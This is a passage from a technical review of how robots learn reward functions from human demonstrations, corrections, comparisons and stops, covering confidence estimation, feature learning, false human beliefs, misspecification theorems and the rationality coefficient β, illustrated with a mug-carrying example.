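With p at 0.1, a push that would have raised the height weight by 0.5 raises it by only 0.05. To relate β̂ to p, the researchers recorded pushes from another 12 people, who were trying to change the arm's distance from the table, its distance from themselves or the angle of the cup. They then varied which of these features the robot had. On average, β̂ was significantly higher when the robot had the feature the person was trying to change.

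In the main test, 12 people corrected a robot arm that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. When the robot lacked the relevant feature, its motion ended up significantly closer to the desired one with confidence estimation than with the ordinary update, and its weights changed less. When it had the feature, the two methods did not differ significantly. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new method, but they did not rate the robot as significantly better at understanding or completing the task. This fits how the method works, since ignoring a push keeps the robot from learning the wrong thing but doesn't teach it what the person wanted.

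An efficient push can still mislead the robot. If someone presses the mug straight down to get it away from their face, the push is a very efficient way to change its height, so the robot applies the full update to the height weight. Bobu and colleagues expect such mistakes to become more common as robots consider more objectives, because some wrong objective will usually fit any single piece of feedback. They suggest collecting varied feedback until no wrong objective can explain all of it.

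### Teaching a new feature

Low confidence doesn't identify what is missing. Feature Expansive Reward Learning (FERL), a 2021 method that *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* describes and extends, lets the person teach the missing feature directly. The person moves the robot's arm from a place where the feature is strong to one where it is weak. This movement, called a feature trace, doesn't have to accomplish any task.

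For the mug, the person would start with the arm in front of their face and move it away in several directions. Height rises in some traces and falls in others, while the distance from the face always grows. A neural network φ learns the feature from the order of the points along each trace, using the Bradley–Terry model:

P(the earlier point has more of the feature) = 1 / (1 + exp(φ(later) − φ(earlier))).

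The training also pushes the network to give all the starting points similar values, and to do the same for the end points. The person doesn't have to give a number for how close is too close, but they must realise that a feature is missing and place the arm where they least want it. The study that extends FERL therefore collects traces with a virtual robot in extended reality, where a bad position can't damage anything.

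A trace that moves the arm can still be ambiguous. If a cup stands beside the laptop, dragging the arm away from the laptop usually moves it away from the cup too. In the study's proposed method, the robot replays the same motion while the person edits the scene until the motion becomes acceptable. Because the arm's motion stays the same, the robot looks for an explanation in the object that the person moved.

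The researchers compared FERL with a relational model, which describes each object by its position relative to the robot's gripper, and with two versions of a graph model, which also represents how objects relate to one another.

| What the robot should learn | Traces that move the robot | Traces that move the laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the laptop | All the models learned it, though one graph model needed more traces | The relational model learned it, the graph models marked too wide an area, and FERL found only small areas over the laptop |
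| Avoid the laptop but not the cup beside it | No model separated the laptop from the cup | The relational model came close to the true feature, the graph models again marked too wide an area, and FERL failed |

The relational model handles both kinds of trace because moving the laptop left changes the model's inputs in the same way as moving the gripper right. In another test, the robot had to avoid the laptop only when it was carrying an open cup. The graph models learned most accurately that a closed cup was harmless, whereas FERL treated open and closed cups alike because it had no information about whether a cup was open.

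The second row is good evidence that scene edits can supply information missing from corrections to the robot. But the researchers made all the traces themselves, so they have not shown that other people would choose useful edits. An edit also leaves some ambiguity, since moving the laptop away from the arm may also move it away from the cup or closer to the edge of the table. Preferences about the robot's speed or posture still require corrections to the robot.

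Both kinds of trace teach the robot what a feature is, but the robot must still learn how much weight to give it. The researchers plan to estimate weights from edits that stop just where the motion becomes acceptable.

A person could instead name the feature. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* reports that learning from people's stated reasons gave up to 1.5 times the reward accuracy of earlier methods when conditions changed, and up to twice their performance on new tasks. However, a reason such as "it passes my face" helps the robot only if it can detect where the face is.

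### Wrong about what the robot will do

Someone who cares only about height should prefer Q, the low path over the laptop, to R, the high path around it. But suppose they wrongly believe the low path will hit the table, which they consider as bad as losing ten units of reward. They will then choose R almost every time. The robot knows the low path is clear, so it infers from their choice that they care about the laptop. With β = 1 and equal priors, it gives this a probability of 88% after one answer and 99.8% after three.

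A robot that assigned a 20% chance to this false belief would be 75% sure after one answer and only 79% sure after three. Repetition adds little because the same false belief would explain all three answers. If the person pushed the arm up or stopped it as it descended, they would reveal their belief as well as their goal.

In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026) tested whether changing people's beliefs changes their feedback. In an online game, 211 people helped plan a route for an elf who had to reach a cookie without falling into holes. The researchers randomly assigned each person a grassy or icy landscape, then randomly chose whether to tell them the ground was stable or slippery. The goal stayed the same. The elf never moved during the games, so nobody could learn from seeing a route succeed or fail.

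Participants rated how likely Elfie was to slip on a route beside the holes. They then gave three kinds of feedback: choosing between two routes, dragging points on a route to correct it, and interrupting a route with obstacles so that Elfie had to replan from there. Interrupting was a variation on an off switch that people could use several times on a route and still get Elfie to the cookie. The researchers scored all three by how closely the resulting routes matched the best routes for slippery or stable ground.

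The table shows, in standard deviations, how the "stable" instruction changed people's responses compared with the "slippery" one. Negative numbers mean lower perceived risk or feedback that favoured routes suited to stable ground.

| Effect of the "stable" instruction | Grassy landscape | Icy landscape |
|---|---|---|
| On the perceived risk of slipping | −1.33 | −0.92 |
| On feedback, through perceived risk | −0.59 | −0.33 |
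| On feedback, by other routes | −0.48 | −0.66 |
| Total effect on feedback | −1.07 | −0.99 |

All the effects in the first three rows were statistically significant, and the second and third add up to about one standard deviation, which is large. Because the researchers assigned the instructions at random, this is strong evidence that the instructions changed the feedback. There is weaker evidence that they did so by changing beliefs, since people's risk ratings were not assigned at random. On ice, about two thirds of the effect was not explained by those ratings. This may be because a single rating measures a belief poorly, or because some people avoided the holes thinking the researchers wanted them to.

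The effects did not differ significantly between the three kinds of feedback, so the trial gave no evidence that switching between them would solve the problem. Demonstrations served only as a baseline measure. Shaheen and colleagues did not learn a reward function from the feedback, so the trial doesn't show how badly a robot would have behaved. But people with the same goal gave different feedback, and a robot that assumed they all understood the ground correctly would have had to attribute the difference to their goals.

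Participants were mostly undergraduates, and the instructions were much blunter than most everyday misunderstandings. A person's beliefs about a real arm might be only slightly wrong, so it matters how much harm a slightly wrong model can cause.

### When a small modelling error stays small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved one discouraging and one encouraging result about how errors in the robot's model of a person affect the reward it infers. They measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the model predicts exactly how the person behaves and grows as the person does more things that are unlikely under the model.

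The discouraging theorem covers tasks with continuous actions, such as setting a mug's height anywhere between 0 and 1. For any set of demonstrations and any model of human behaviour, there is a possible person whose behaviour is as close to the model as one likes, but for whom the squared distance between the true reward and the one the robot infers is more than half the largest possible.

The proof gives this person a very odd habit. Suppose the robot sees a single demonstration, with the mug at a height of almost exactly 1, and infers that the person likes the mug high. In fact, people who want it low are a billion times more likely than the model predicts to choose a height within a tiny interval around that value, while people who want it high have no such habit. If the interval is narrow enough, people hardly ever choose a height inside it, so the model is almost perfect on average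 even though it is badly wrong about the one demonstration the robot saw.

Hong and colleagues consider such a case unlikely in practice, because someone has to design the habit around the exact demonstrations. Their encouraging theorem rules it out by requiring the person's behaviour and the robot's model to be strongly log-concave in the weights. Roughly, as a weight increases, an action that has started to become less likely must not become more likely again. The average error over possible sets of demonstrations then satisfies

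average of ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × model error,

where θ̃ contains the inferred weights, θ* contains the true ones, and c is larger when behaviour depends more sharply on the weights. If c is 2 and the model error is 0.04, the typical error in the weights is at most about 0.2. The left side is a squared error, so to halve this limit, researchers would have to cut the model error to a quarter.

Ordinary behaviour can violate the condition. Hong and colleagues describe a three-by-three grid in which going up is best when an unknown reward is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6. A designer who relied on the bound in this case could infer a very wrong reward without any warning.

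For false beliefs, they also limit the model error itself. It is at most

2 × |A| × R_max × Δ / (1 − γ)²,

where |A| is the number of actions, R_max is the largest reward, Δ is the largest gap between what the person and the robot expect an action to do, and γ is the discount factor, which sets how much future rewards count. The limit shrinks to zero with Δ, but it can be very loose. In one of their grids, with five actions, a reward of 3 at the goal and γ = 0.98, it is 75,000 times Δ. A gap of just 0.01 therefore allows a model error of 750. Unless c is very large, the resulting limit on the squared reward error is far above 9, the most it could be in that grid.

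The experiments are therefore more informative about the size of real errors. In three grids with lava, simulated people underestimated how often they would slip or cared too little about the future. In the game Lunar Lander, simulated players misjudged the effect of their thrusters or were still learning to land. In every case, small errors in the model of the person led to small errors in the inferred reward.

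The researchers then collected landings from ten real people, who tended to underestimate gravity and crash before they reached the pad. They trained a neural network to imitate this behaviour and gradually moved the robot's model from near-perfect play towards the imitation. The reward estimate improved as the model got closer to the imitation, with no sign of a sudden large error.

This supports further work on models of people, but the experiments were easier than the problem a robot faces in a home. Each had only one unknown number to infer, such as the position of the landing pad, and the researchers knew which way to adjust the model to make it more accurate. The theorem also assumes that the true reward is among the robot's hypotheses, so it does not cover cases where the person cares about their face and the robot has no feature for it.

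### Which errors unlimited data can overcome

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) ask what happens if the robot has unlimited demonstrations but the wrong model of the person. By one of their two standards, learning succeeds if the learned reward leads to the same best behaviour as the true reward, and by the other, it succeeds if both rewards rank every possible policy in the same order.

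| The robot's model of the person | Errors it tolerates if only the best behaviour must match | Errors it tolerates if the whole ranking must match |
|---|---|---|
| Always acts optimally | None | None, and the ranking can be wrong even if the model is right |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, as long as the person's most likely actions are always the best ones | Only a wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, but with no simple description | Only a wrong weight on randomness |

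The Boltzmann model tolerates the most human error. If someone chooses the low path 60% of the time when the formula predicts 88%, the robot can still learn that low is best. It may learn the wrong strength of preference, which matters when it has to trade height against something else. But the model can't accommodate the person who thinks that the low path hits the table, because their most likely choice isn't the best one. More demonstrations from them would only strengthen the robot's wrong conclusion.

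None of the three models is robust to a wrong account of how actions affect the world, or to a wrong discount factor. This need not contradict Hong and colleagues, because Skalse and Abate require an exact match. They expect a slightly wrong account to lead to slightly wrong behaviour, but leave that analysis to later work. The sensitivity to the discount factor surprised them, since researchers often choose its value fairly arbitrarily.

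Their results also qualify the main argument for learning objectives, that objectives carry over to new situations. Even if the model of the person is correct, none of the three models can guarantee that a reward learned in one environment will lead to the right behaviour once actions have different effects. However, the proof allows almost any reward function. A robot that already knows that only a few features matter can go wrong in fewer ways, and the guarantee may be possible in some such cases.

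### Telling a goal from a mistake

To avoid errors from a wrong model of the person, a robot could try to learn both the model and the reward from the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this can fail however much behaviour the robot sees. According to Skalse and Abate's summary of the result, if a robot learns the model and the reward together and prefers the simplest combination, there will always be solutions that fit the data but get the person's goals badly wrong.

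For example, three accounts of the person predict the choice of R over Q. The person may care about the laptop and understand the paths. They may instead care about height and believe that Q hits the table. Or they may want the laptop exposed and reliably choose the opposite of what they want. The third account is no more complicated than the first, though it sounds absurd to us, because it only reverses both the goal and the way the person pursues it. To reject it, the robot needs an assumption about people that their behaviour alone can't provide.

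Later researchers looked for such assumptions or for additional evidence. Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn people's biases and rewards in two separate steps, using demonstrations from several similar tasks. According to Hong and colleagues, Shah's team found this difficult without prior knowledge about the biases. Chan and colleagues (2021) started from biases that psychologists had described. They confirmed that the wrong model of a person can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that a more accurate model reduces them. A robot that has an accurate model of a person's bias can learn more from that person than from someone who acts optimally, because a predictable mistake may reveal what the person was trying to do.

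These results show that practical progress is possible when researchers know something about how people err. They don't refute the impossibility theorem, which assumes no such knowledge.

To deal with false beliefs, the robot can try to infer what the person thinks its actions do. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) presents a method that does this, then adjusts the person's commands to have the effect the person expected. In simulations on a seven-by-seven grid, the method worked best when the simulated user misunderstood the controls in the same way everywhere. Learning was much harder when the misunderstanding varied from square to square. A person who thinks one spot on the table is higher than it is may therefore be harder to understand than one who always reverses up and down.

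Shaheen and colleagues cite a 2020 method by Gong and Zhang that estimates the reward and the person's beliefs together. Gong and Zhang found that a robot can infer the opposite of what a person wants if it ignores that person's false beliefs.

The robot could also ask whether the person expects the low path to hit the table, much as people were asked about slipping in the trial, or show them that it doesn't. But Shaheen and colleagues warn that people may keep a belief despite contrary evidence, and that a cautious person may never let the robot show them any. For example, someone who stops the arm whenever it starts to descend will never see it clear the table.

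## Weighing and combining kinds of feedback

Over a few weeks, the same person might demonstrate a task to a robot, push the arm when it goes wrong and answer some questions. Jeon and colleagues describe how a robot can combine all of this in one belief. For each set of weights θ, it calculates the probability of every piece of feedback and multiplies the results:

P(c₁, …, cₙ | θ) = P(c₁ | θ, β₁) × … × P(cₙ | θ, βₙ).

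Each piece of feedback keeps its own choice set and grounding, and each type can have its own rationality coefficient β.

Suppose someone uses an awkward joystick to demonstrate R, the high path around the laptop. The robot then asks "Q or R?", and they pick Q, the low path over the laptop. Their β is 0.25 with the joystick and 1 when they answer questions. The demonstration multiplies the odds of "height matters" by exp(−0.5), or 0.61, and the answer multiplies them by 7.39. With equal priors, the probability of "height matters" is then 0.818. A robot that used β = 1 for both would stay at 0.5, because the demonstration and the answer would cancel out.

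The multiplication assumes that the pieces of feedback are independent once we know θ. This fails if one mistake affects several of them. Someone who wrongly believes that the low path hits the table will demonstrate R and also pick R over Q. With β = 1 for both, the robot assigns a 98% probability to their caring about the laptop, because it treats two results of the same false belief as independent evidence.

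### What a wrong β costs

If the robot assumes β = 1, seeing the person pick Q over R raises its probability for "height matters" from 0.5 to 0.881. If the person's β is really 0.25, the probability should rise only to 0.622. A person this unreliable gives the wrong answer 38% of the time. If the robot asks three times, at least two answers will be wrong 32% of the time, and the robot will then be at least 88% sure of the wrong preference.

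Many researchers leave β out of the formula, which sets it to 1, or use one value for every type of feedback. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested how much this harms learning. Their simulated people wanted a robot to cross a 10-by-10 grid of coloured tiles, and the robot had to learn what each of the four colours was worth. It received five demonstrations, five comparisons or five stops.

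A robot that assumed people were much more reliable than they were had a much higher performance loss than a robot with the right β. Underestimating their reliability hardly changed the loss. The learned weights were less accurate in both cases, but in the second they still led to similar behaviour.

Ghosal and colleagues argue that this asymmetry arises partly because a higher assumed β makes the robot more confident in whatever the feedback suggests. When someone makes a mistake, a higher β also makes their true objective look exponentially less likely. If a person who cares about height picks R over Q by accident, the probability of that choice under their true objective is 0.378 at β = 0.25, 0.119 at β = 1 and about 0.00005 at β = 5.

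The third argument, that a low β does no harm if the person never makes mistakes, does not hold in general. It relies on the person's true reward function always being among the best-fitting ones, but the proof of this leaves out the denominator of the Boltzmann formula. Suppose such a person puts half their weight on height and half on the laptop. Asked to choose between P and Q, which both cross the laptop, they pick Q. At any finite β above zero, a reward function that counts only height gives Q a higher probability than the true one does, so the robot finds that it fits better.

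Underestimating β can also reduce the reward from a single decision. Suppose the person has picked Q over R, something now blocks S, and the robot can either take Q or wait for S to clear, which reduces its reward by half a unit. If the person's β is 0.25, the robot should wait, but if it assumes 1 it will take Q and lose 0.26 units on average. If the person's β is 1, the robot should take Q, but if it assumes 0.25 it will wait and lose the same amount. Ghosal and colleagues' advice to err on the low side is a sensible default for unreliable people, but a robot that follows it can still make the worse choice.

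### Measuring reliability

To estimate β, Ghosal and colleagues give people a known reward function, ask for feedback based on it, and find the β that makes this feedback most probable. For the mug, they could tell someone to pretend that only height matters and ask questions like "Q or R?". A person who chooses the low path 88 times out of 100 has a β of about 1, and someone who chooses it 62 times has a β of about 0.25. Researchers have to repeat the procedure for each type of feedback. In the simulations, 20 pieces of feedback were enough to estimate β with an average error of about 0.05.

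A fitted β can also help when people's errors are systematic, even though the Boltzmann formula describes random errors. Ghosal and colleagues simulated three kinds of bias.

| Bias | What the person gets wrong | Did fitting β improve learning from demonstrations? |
|---|---|---|
| Myopia | They give too little weight to later rewards | Yes |
| Extremal bias | They judge a path mostly by its most intense moments | Yes |
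| Optimism or pessimism | They misjudge how likely good outcomes are | No |

For people who were both myopic and prone to extremal bias, fitting β reduced the normalised performance loss from 0.37 to 0.11. A robot with an exact model of both biases had a loss of 0.05.

Myopia is easier to account for than optimism because the best-fitting β stays about the same whatever the person wants, so a value measured with one reward function also works for another. For an optimist, the best-fitting β varies with the reward function, and when the optimism was strong, no reward function explained the behaviour well at any β. Fitting β also worked less well for extremely myopic people, even though the formula matched their behaviour closely, because all the candidate reward functions explained that behaviour about equally well.

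How much fitting β helps also depends on the type of feedback. With myopic people, it clearly helped the robot learn from comparisons but made little difference to what the robot learned from stops.

Seven people aged 21 to 58 then tried the same kind of grid game. Each gave 25 demonstrations and 25 comparisons, five of each for each of five reward functions shown on the screen. The researchers deliberately made demonstrating hard by having the game advance six steps a second and the marker keep sliding if a participant did not press a key in time. For comparisons, people had unlimited time and could see how long each path spent on each colour.

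For each reward function, the robot fitted β to the person's feedback on the other four. Fitting β significantly improved learning from demonstrations compared with assuming β = 1 (p = 0.02). It made no significant difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was clearest when the robot could choose between demonstrations and comparisons (p = 0.0001).

This evidence from real people is useful, but there were only seven participants, and the difference in reliability was built into the interface. They also followed someone else's reward function throughout, and might choose more carefully, or less consistently, if the coffee and laptop were their own. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that giving people a known reward function may be difficult in some settings. Bobu and colleagues' robot doesn't need this step because it infers β and the weights together,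 but it can then mistake a missing feature for unreliability.

### When a question beats a demonstration

Ghosal and colleagues found that whether a demonstration or a comparison is more informative depends on β. In their simulations, demonstrations gave the most information when people were reliable (high β). Comparisons gave more when people were unreliable (low β), even with the same β for both, and even though a person giving a demonstration chooses from every possible path instead of two.

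We can reproduce this by making the mug problem slightly harder. Suppose a person wants the mug carried either high or low, and either the short way over the laptop or the long way around it. All four combinations are equally likely, and getting either feature right is worth two units more than getting it wrong. Besides P, Q, R and S, there are four paths that everyone values halfway between the best and worst. The table gives the expected information gain in bits.

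| Reliability | Demonstration | "Q or R?" (both features differ) | "Q or P?" (only height differs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.25 | 0.045 | 0.080 | 0.044 |
| β = 1 | 0.666 | 0.435 | 0.473 |
| β = 2 | 1.625 | 0.498 | 0.870 |

An unreliable person often demonstrates one of the middling paths, which teaches the robot nothing. The robot can avoid this by asking a question that leaves those paths out. A reliable person will usually demonstrate their favourite path, which reveals both preferences at once, whereas the answer to a question gives at most one bit.

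This complicates the common advice to start with demonstrations and refine the result with questions. Palan and colleagues proposed that order in 2019, and *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, which includes their work, presents a proof that it is the most efficient. Intuitively, it lets the robot aim its questions at whatever the demonstrations left unclear.

Jeon and colleagues' simulations led to the same advice. Demonstrations were most useful at first and comparisons later, and the robot learned more from both than from demonstrations alone. But the robot treated every piece of feedback as a hard constraint and the simulated people never made mistakes, which are the conditions in which demonstrations do best. The proof also covers the order of the two types, not whether a demonstration is worth asking for. If someone's β with a joystick is 0.25, the robot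 may do better to start with questions.

### Choosing what to ask for

A robot can choose between types of feedback the same way it chooses between questions, by calculating the expected information gain of each. The assumed β then affects both what the robot asks for and how it interprets the response.

Suppose that in the harder mug problem someone's β is 0.25 for demonstrations and 1 for questions. A robot that assumes 1 for both expects 0.666 bits of information from a demonstration and 0.473 from the best question in the table, so it asks for a demonstration. The demonstration actually provides only 0.045 bits, and the robot will also treat it as stronger evidence than it is.

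Ghosal and colleagues separated the two effects in simulation by giving the robot the correct β values for only one of the two steps.

| True β for demonstrations, comparisons and stops | β assumed for all three | Where the right values mattered most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 10 and 1 | 1 | Choosing what to ask for |
| 1, 0.5 and 0.1 | 10 | Interpreting the response |

In the first row, the robot underestimated how well people answered comparisons, so it used them too little. Underestimating how well people give feedback is therefore less safe when the robot has to choose between types of feedback, because it can make the robot overlook the most informative type.

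The calculation should also include the person's time and effort. Suppose β is 1 for all feedback, a demonstration takes a minute and a question takes ten seconds. The demonstration gives 0.666 bits, while two questions, one about height and one about the laptop, give 0.946 bits in 20 seconds. Jeon and colleagues note that a robot can easily include time and effort, although someone still has to decide how much information justifies a minute of the person's time. Ghosal and colleagues left both to future work, so their results show which feedback is most informative per request, which may not be the most informative per minute.

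### The choice to push or stop

When people can give several types of feedback, their choice of type is itself evidence. Jeon and colleagues call this the meta-choice. They model it with a second Boltzmann formula, in which the probability of choosing type i is proportional to

exp(β₀ × average reward the person can expect from using type i).

Here β₀ represents how reliably people choose the type that suits their objective, separately from how well they use it.

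In the earlier stop-button example, the robot was halfway along P and about to reach the laptop. When the person had only a stop button, pressing it raised the probability that the laptop matters from 0.5 to 0.594. Suppose the person could also have pushed the arm down, but not sideways. Someone who cares about height would gain one unit by doing so, while someone who cares about the laptop would gain nothing.

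If we allow for the chance that people end up doing nothing and set β₀ = 1, someone who cares about the laptop chooses the button over a push with probability 0.675, compared with 0.325 for someone who cares about height. After a stop, the probability that the laptop matters now rises to 0.752, because a person who cared about height would probably have pushed.

Jeon and colleagues tested the idea with simulated people who could correct a robot or switch it off as it crossed a grid with lava. In one layout, every possible correction led through lava, so people tended to switch the robot off. In another, correcting it was the better choice. A robot that took the meta-choice into account learned more in both layouts, and its advantage grew with β₀.

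But when the simulated people chose between the two at random, a robot that treated their choice as informative had a high performance loss. Jeon and colleagues conclude that ignoring the meta-choice is safer if people choose poorly. They have not tested the model on real people, who may press a button because it is closer, or because they don't know that the robot learns from pushes. The researchers note that a fuller model could include the effort each type of feedback takes.

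### One learner for three kinds of feedback

*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) combines the three types of feedback without giving the robot a list of features. Instead, a neural network learns to score the robot's states directly. To train it on demonstrations and corrections, the robot makes slightly altered copies of what the person did and applies the Bradley–Terry model as if the person had preferred their own version to each copy. The corrected part of a motion must also score higher than the robot's original motion. For preferences, the robot compares only the trajectories that the person ranked. The robot trains three networks and can ask the person about pairs of trajectories on which the networks disagree.

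This amounts to assuming a small choice set. The robot assumes that someone with a limited joystick rejected every slightly different path, but not that they rejected a completely different one. If a person with a tired arm carries the mug at 30 centimetres instead of 25, the robot learns that 30 is better than 28. The method has no separate β for each type of feedback. A designer can change the balance by generating more copies for one type than another, but Mehta and Losey gave the types equal importance.

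In simulation, two demonstrations, two corrections and two preferences led to a lower performance loss than six pieces of feedback of only one or two types. This was about as good as a Bayesian method given all the relevant features in advance. In another simulation, using only demonstrations and corrections, established methods did as well or better when they had all the features, but usually did worse when features were missing.

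Fifteen people then taught a real robot arm, five for each of three tasks: carrying a cup close to the table, keeping away from the person, and scooping and pouring with a cup. Everyone used four learning methods and gave each one six pieces of feedback. The combined method had a lower performance loss than all three alternatives at keeping away from the person. On the other two tasks, it significantly outperformed two of the alternatives but not the third, behaviour cloning. Participants rated it the best learner but did not find it significantly easier to teach.

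The study shows that the whole system worked well with real people, but it does not isolate the benefit of mixing feedback. The four methods differed in how they learned as well as in the feedback they received, and only the simulation tested the new method with demonstrations alone.

With two of the older methods, participants could also have corrected the robot, but they kept giving full demonstrations because it was still performing so badly. Their meta-choice, or choice of feedback type, therefore depended on how much the robot had learned. A robot would need to account for this before treating the meta-choice as evidence of what they wanted.

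### Six kinds of simulated feedback

Metz and colleagues compared more types of feedback on a larger scale. They generated 10,000 pieces of each type for ten simulated tasks, including walking, driving and moving an object. The six types were ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions and comparisons of descriptions. A description gave an average score to a group of similar situations and actions.

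Descriptions and comparisons of descriptions generally led to the best behaviour, though demonstrations did best on a swimming task. When the researchers added noise, the rewards learned from ratings and comparisons moved further from the true reward than those learned from descriptions. But closeness to the true reward did not predict performance well. In one task, robots trained on demonstrations could walk almost as well as an expert even though their learned reward correlated little with the true one.

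Combining all six types of feedback was not reliably better than using one. An average of the six reward models matched the best single type on one running task but did no better than the average single type on a walking task. In a preliminary experiment, combinations that left out corrections, the weakest type, did better than those that included them. Adding a poor source can therefore make results worse if the robot weights it the same as a good one. Giving less weight to models with more uncertain predictions did not remove the failures.

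These results do not show which type of feedback a person should use. A program calculated the ratings and descriptions from the true reward, while the demonstrations and corrections came from imperfect trained policies. People would also find it hard to score a group of similar joint positions and movements, and nobody would give a household robot 10,000 answers. Metz and colleagues recommend measuring the errors real people make with each type.

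### Asking about what demonstrations missed

A robot can also use one type of feedback to fill gaps left by another. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) build on their earlier method for detecting features that people neglected while demonstrating. The robot asks preference queries about those features instead of requesting more demonstrations.

The ten mug demonstrations, for example, left the robot with a weight of zero for the laptop. A robot that starts asking questions with that belief may need several of them to correct it. The new method divides the features into three groups and edits the belief before asking any questions.

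| What the robot thinks of the feature | What it does with the learned weight |
|---|---|
| The person demonstrated it well | Keeps the estimate and its uncertainty |
| The person neglected it | Discards the estimate and treats all values as equally plausible |
| It is irrelevant to the task | Pulls the weight towards zero |

After these edits, most of the remaining uncertainty is about the neglected features, so a robot that chooses questions by information gain asks about those. For the mug, it might show P and R, which are equally high but differ in whether they cross the laptop. It can also tell the person which feature to focus on, and then assume that their answer depends only on that feature.

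In simulations with two household scenes, the edited belief led to 13.0% more reward than the standard method after five questions and 11.3% more after ten. Editing the belief did worse at the start when it wrongly classed a well-demonstrated feature as neglected, because it discarded a good estimate.

Explanations helped early on, but when only one feature was missing, the benefit later declined. The robot can't learn how to balance the laptop against height from answers about the laptop alone. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the person's attention again as the robot learns, but have not yet tested this.

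Twelve people answered questions about simulated motions of a robot arm carrying coffee. Both the edited belief and the explanations significantly improved the learned reward after ten questions, and they worked better together than their separate effects would suggest. When the robot explained what it was unsure about, participants found the questions easier to answer and the purpose of the questions clearer. They did not significantly prefer the explanations overall, and some disliked having to set the other features aside.

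The researchers told participants what to want and told the robot which feature was missing. The study is therefore good evidence that people can give useful answers to targeted questions, but it did not test whether the robot can identify the missing feature from real people's demonstrations.

Merker and colleagues also compared the workload of answering questions with that of the 12 people who had given extra demonstrations in their earlier study. Answering questions, which didn't require moving the arm, was much less physically demanding, with an average score of 3.8 compared with 31.7 for demonstrations. Overall workload was 17.4 compared with 24.2, but the difference was not significant. Without physical demand, the scores were closer, at 20.1 and 22.7. There was no clear evidence that answering questions took less mental effort.
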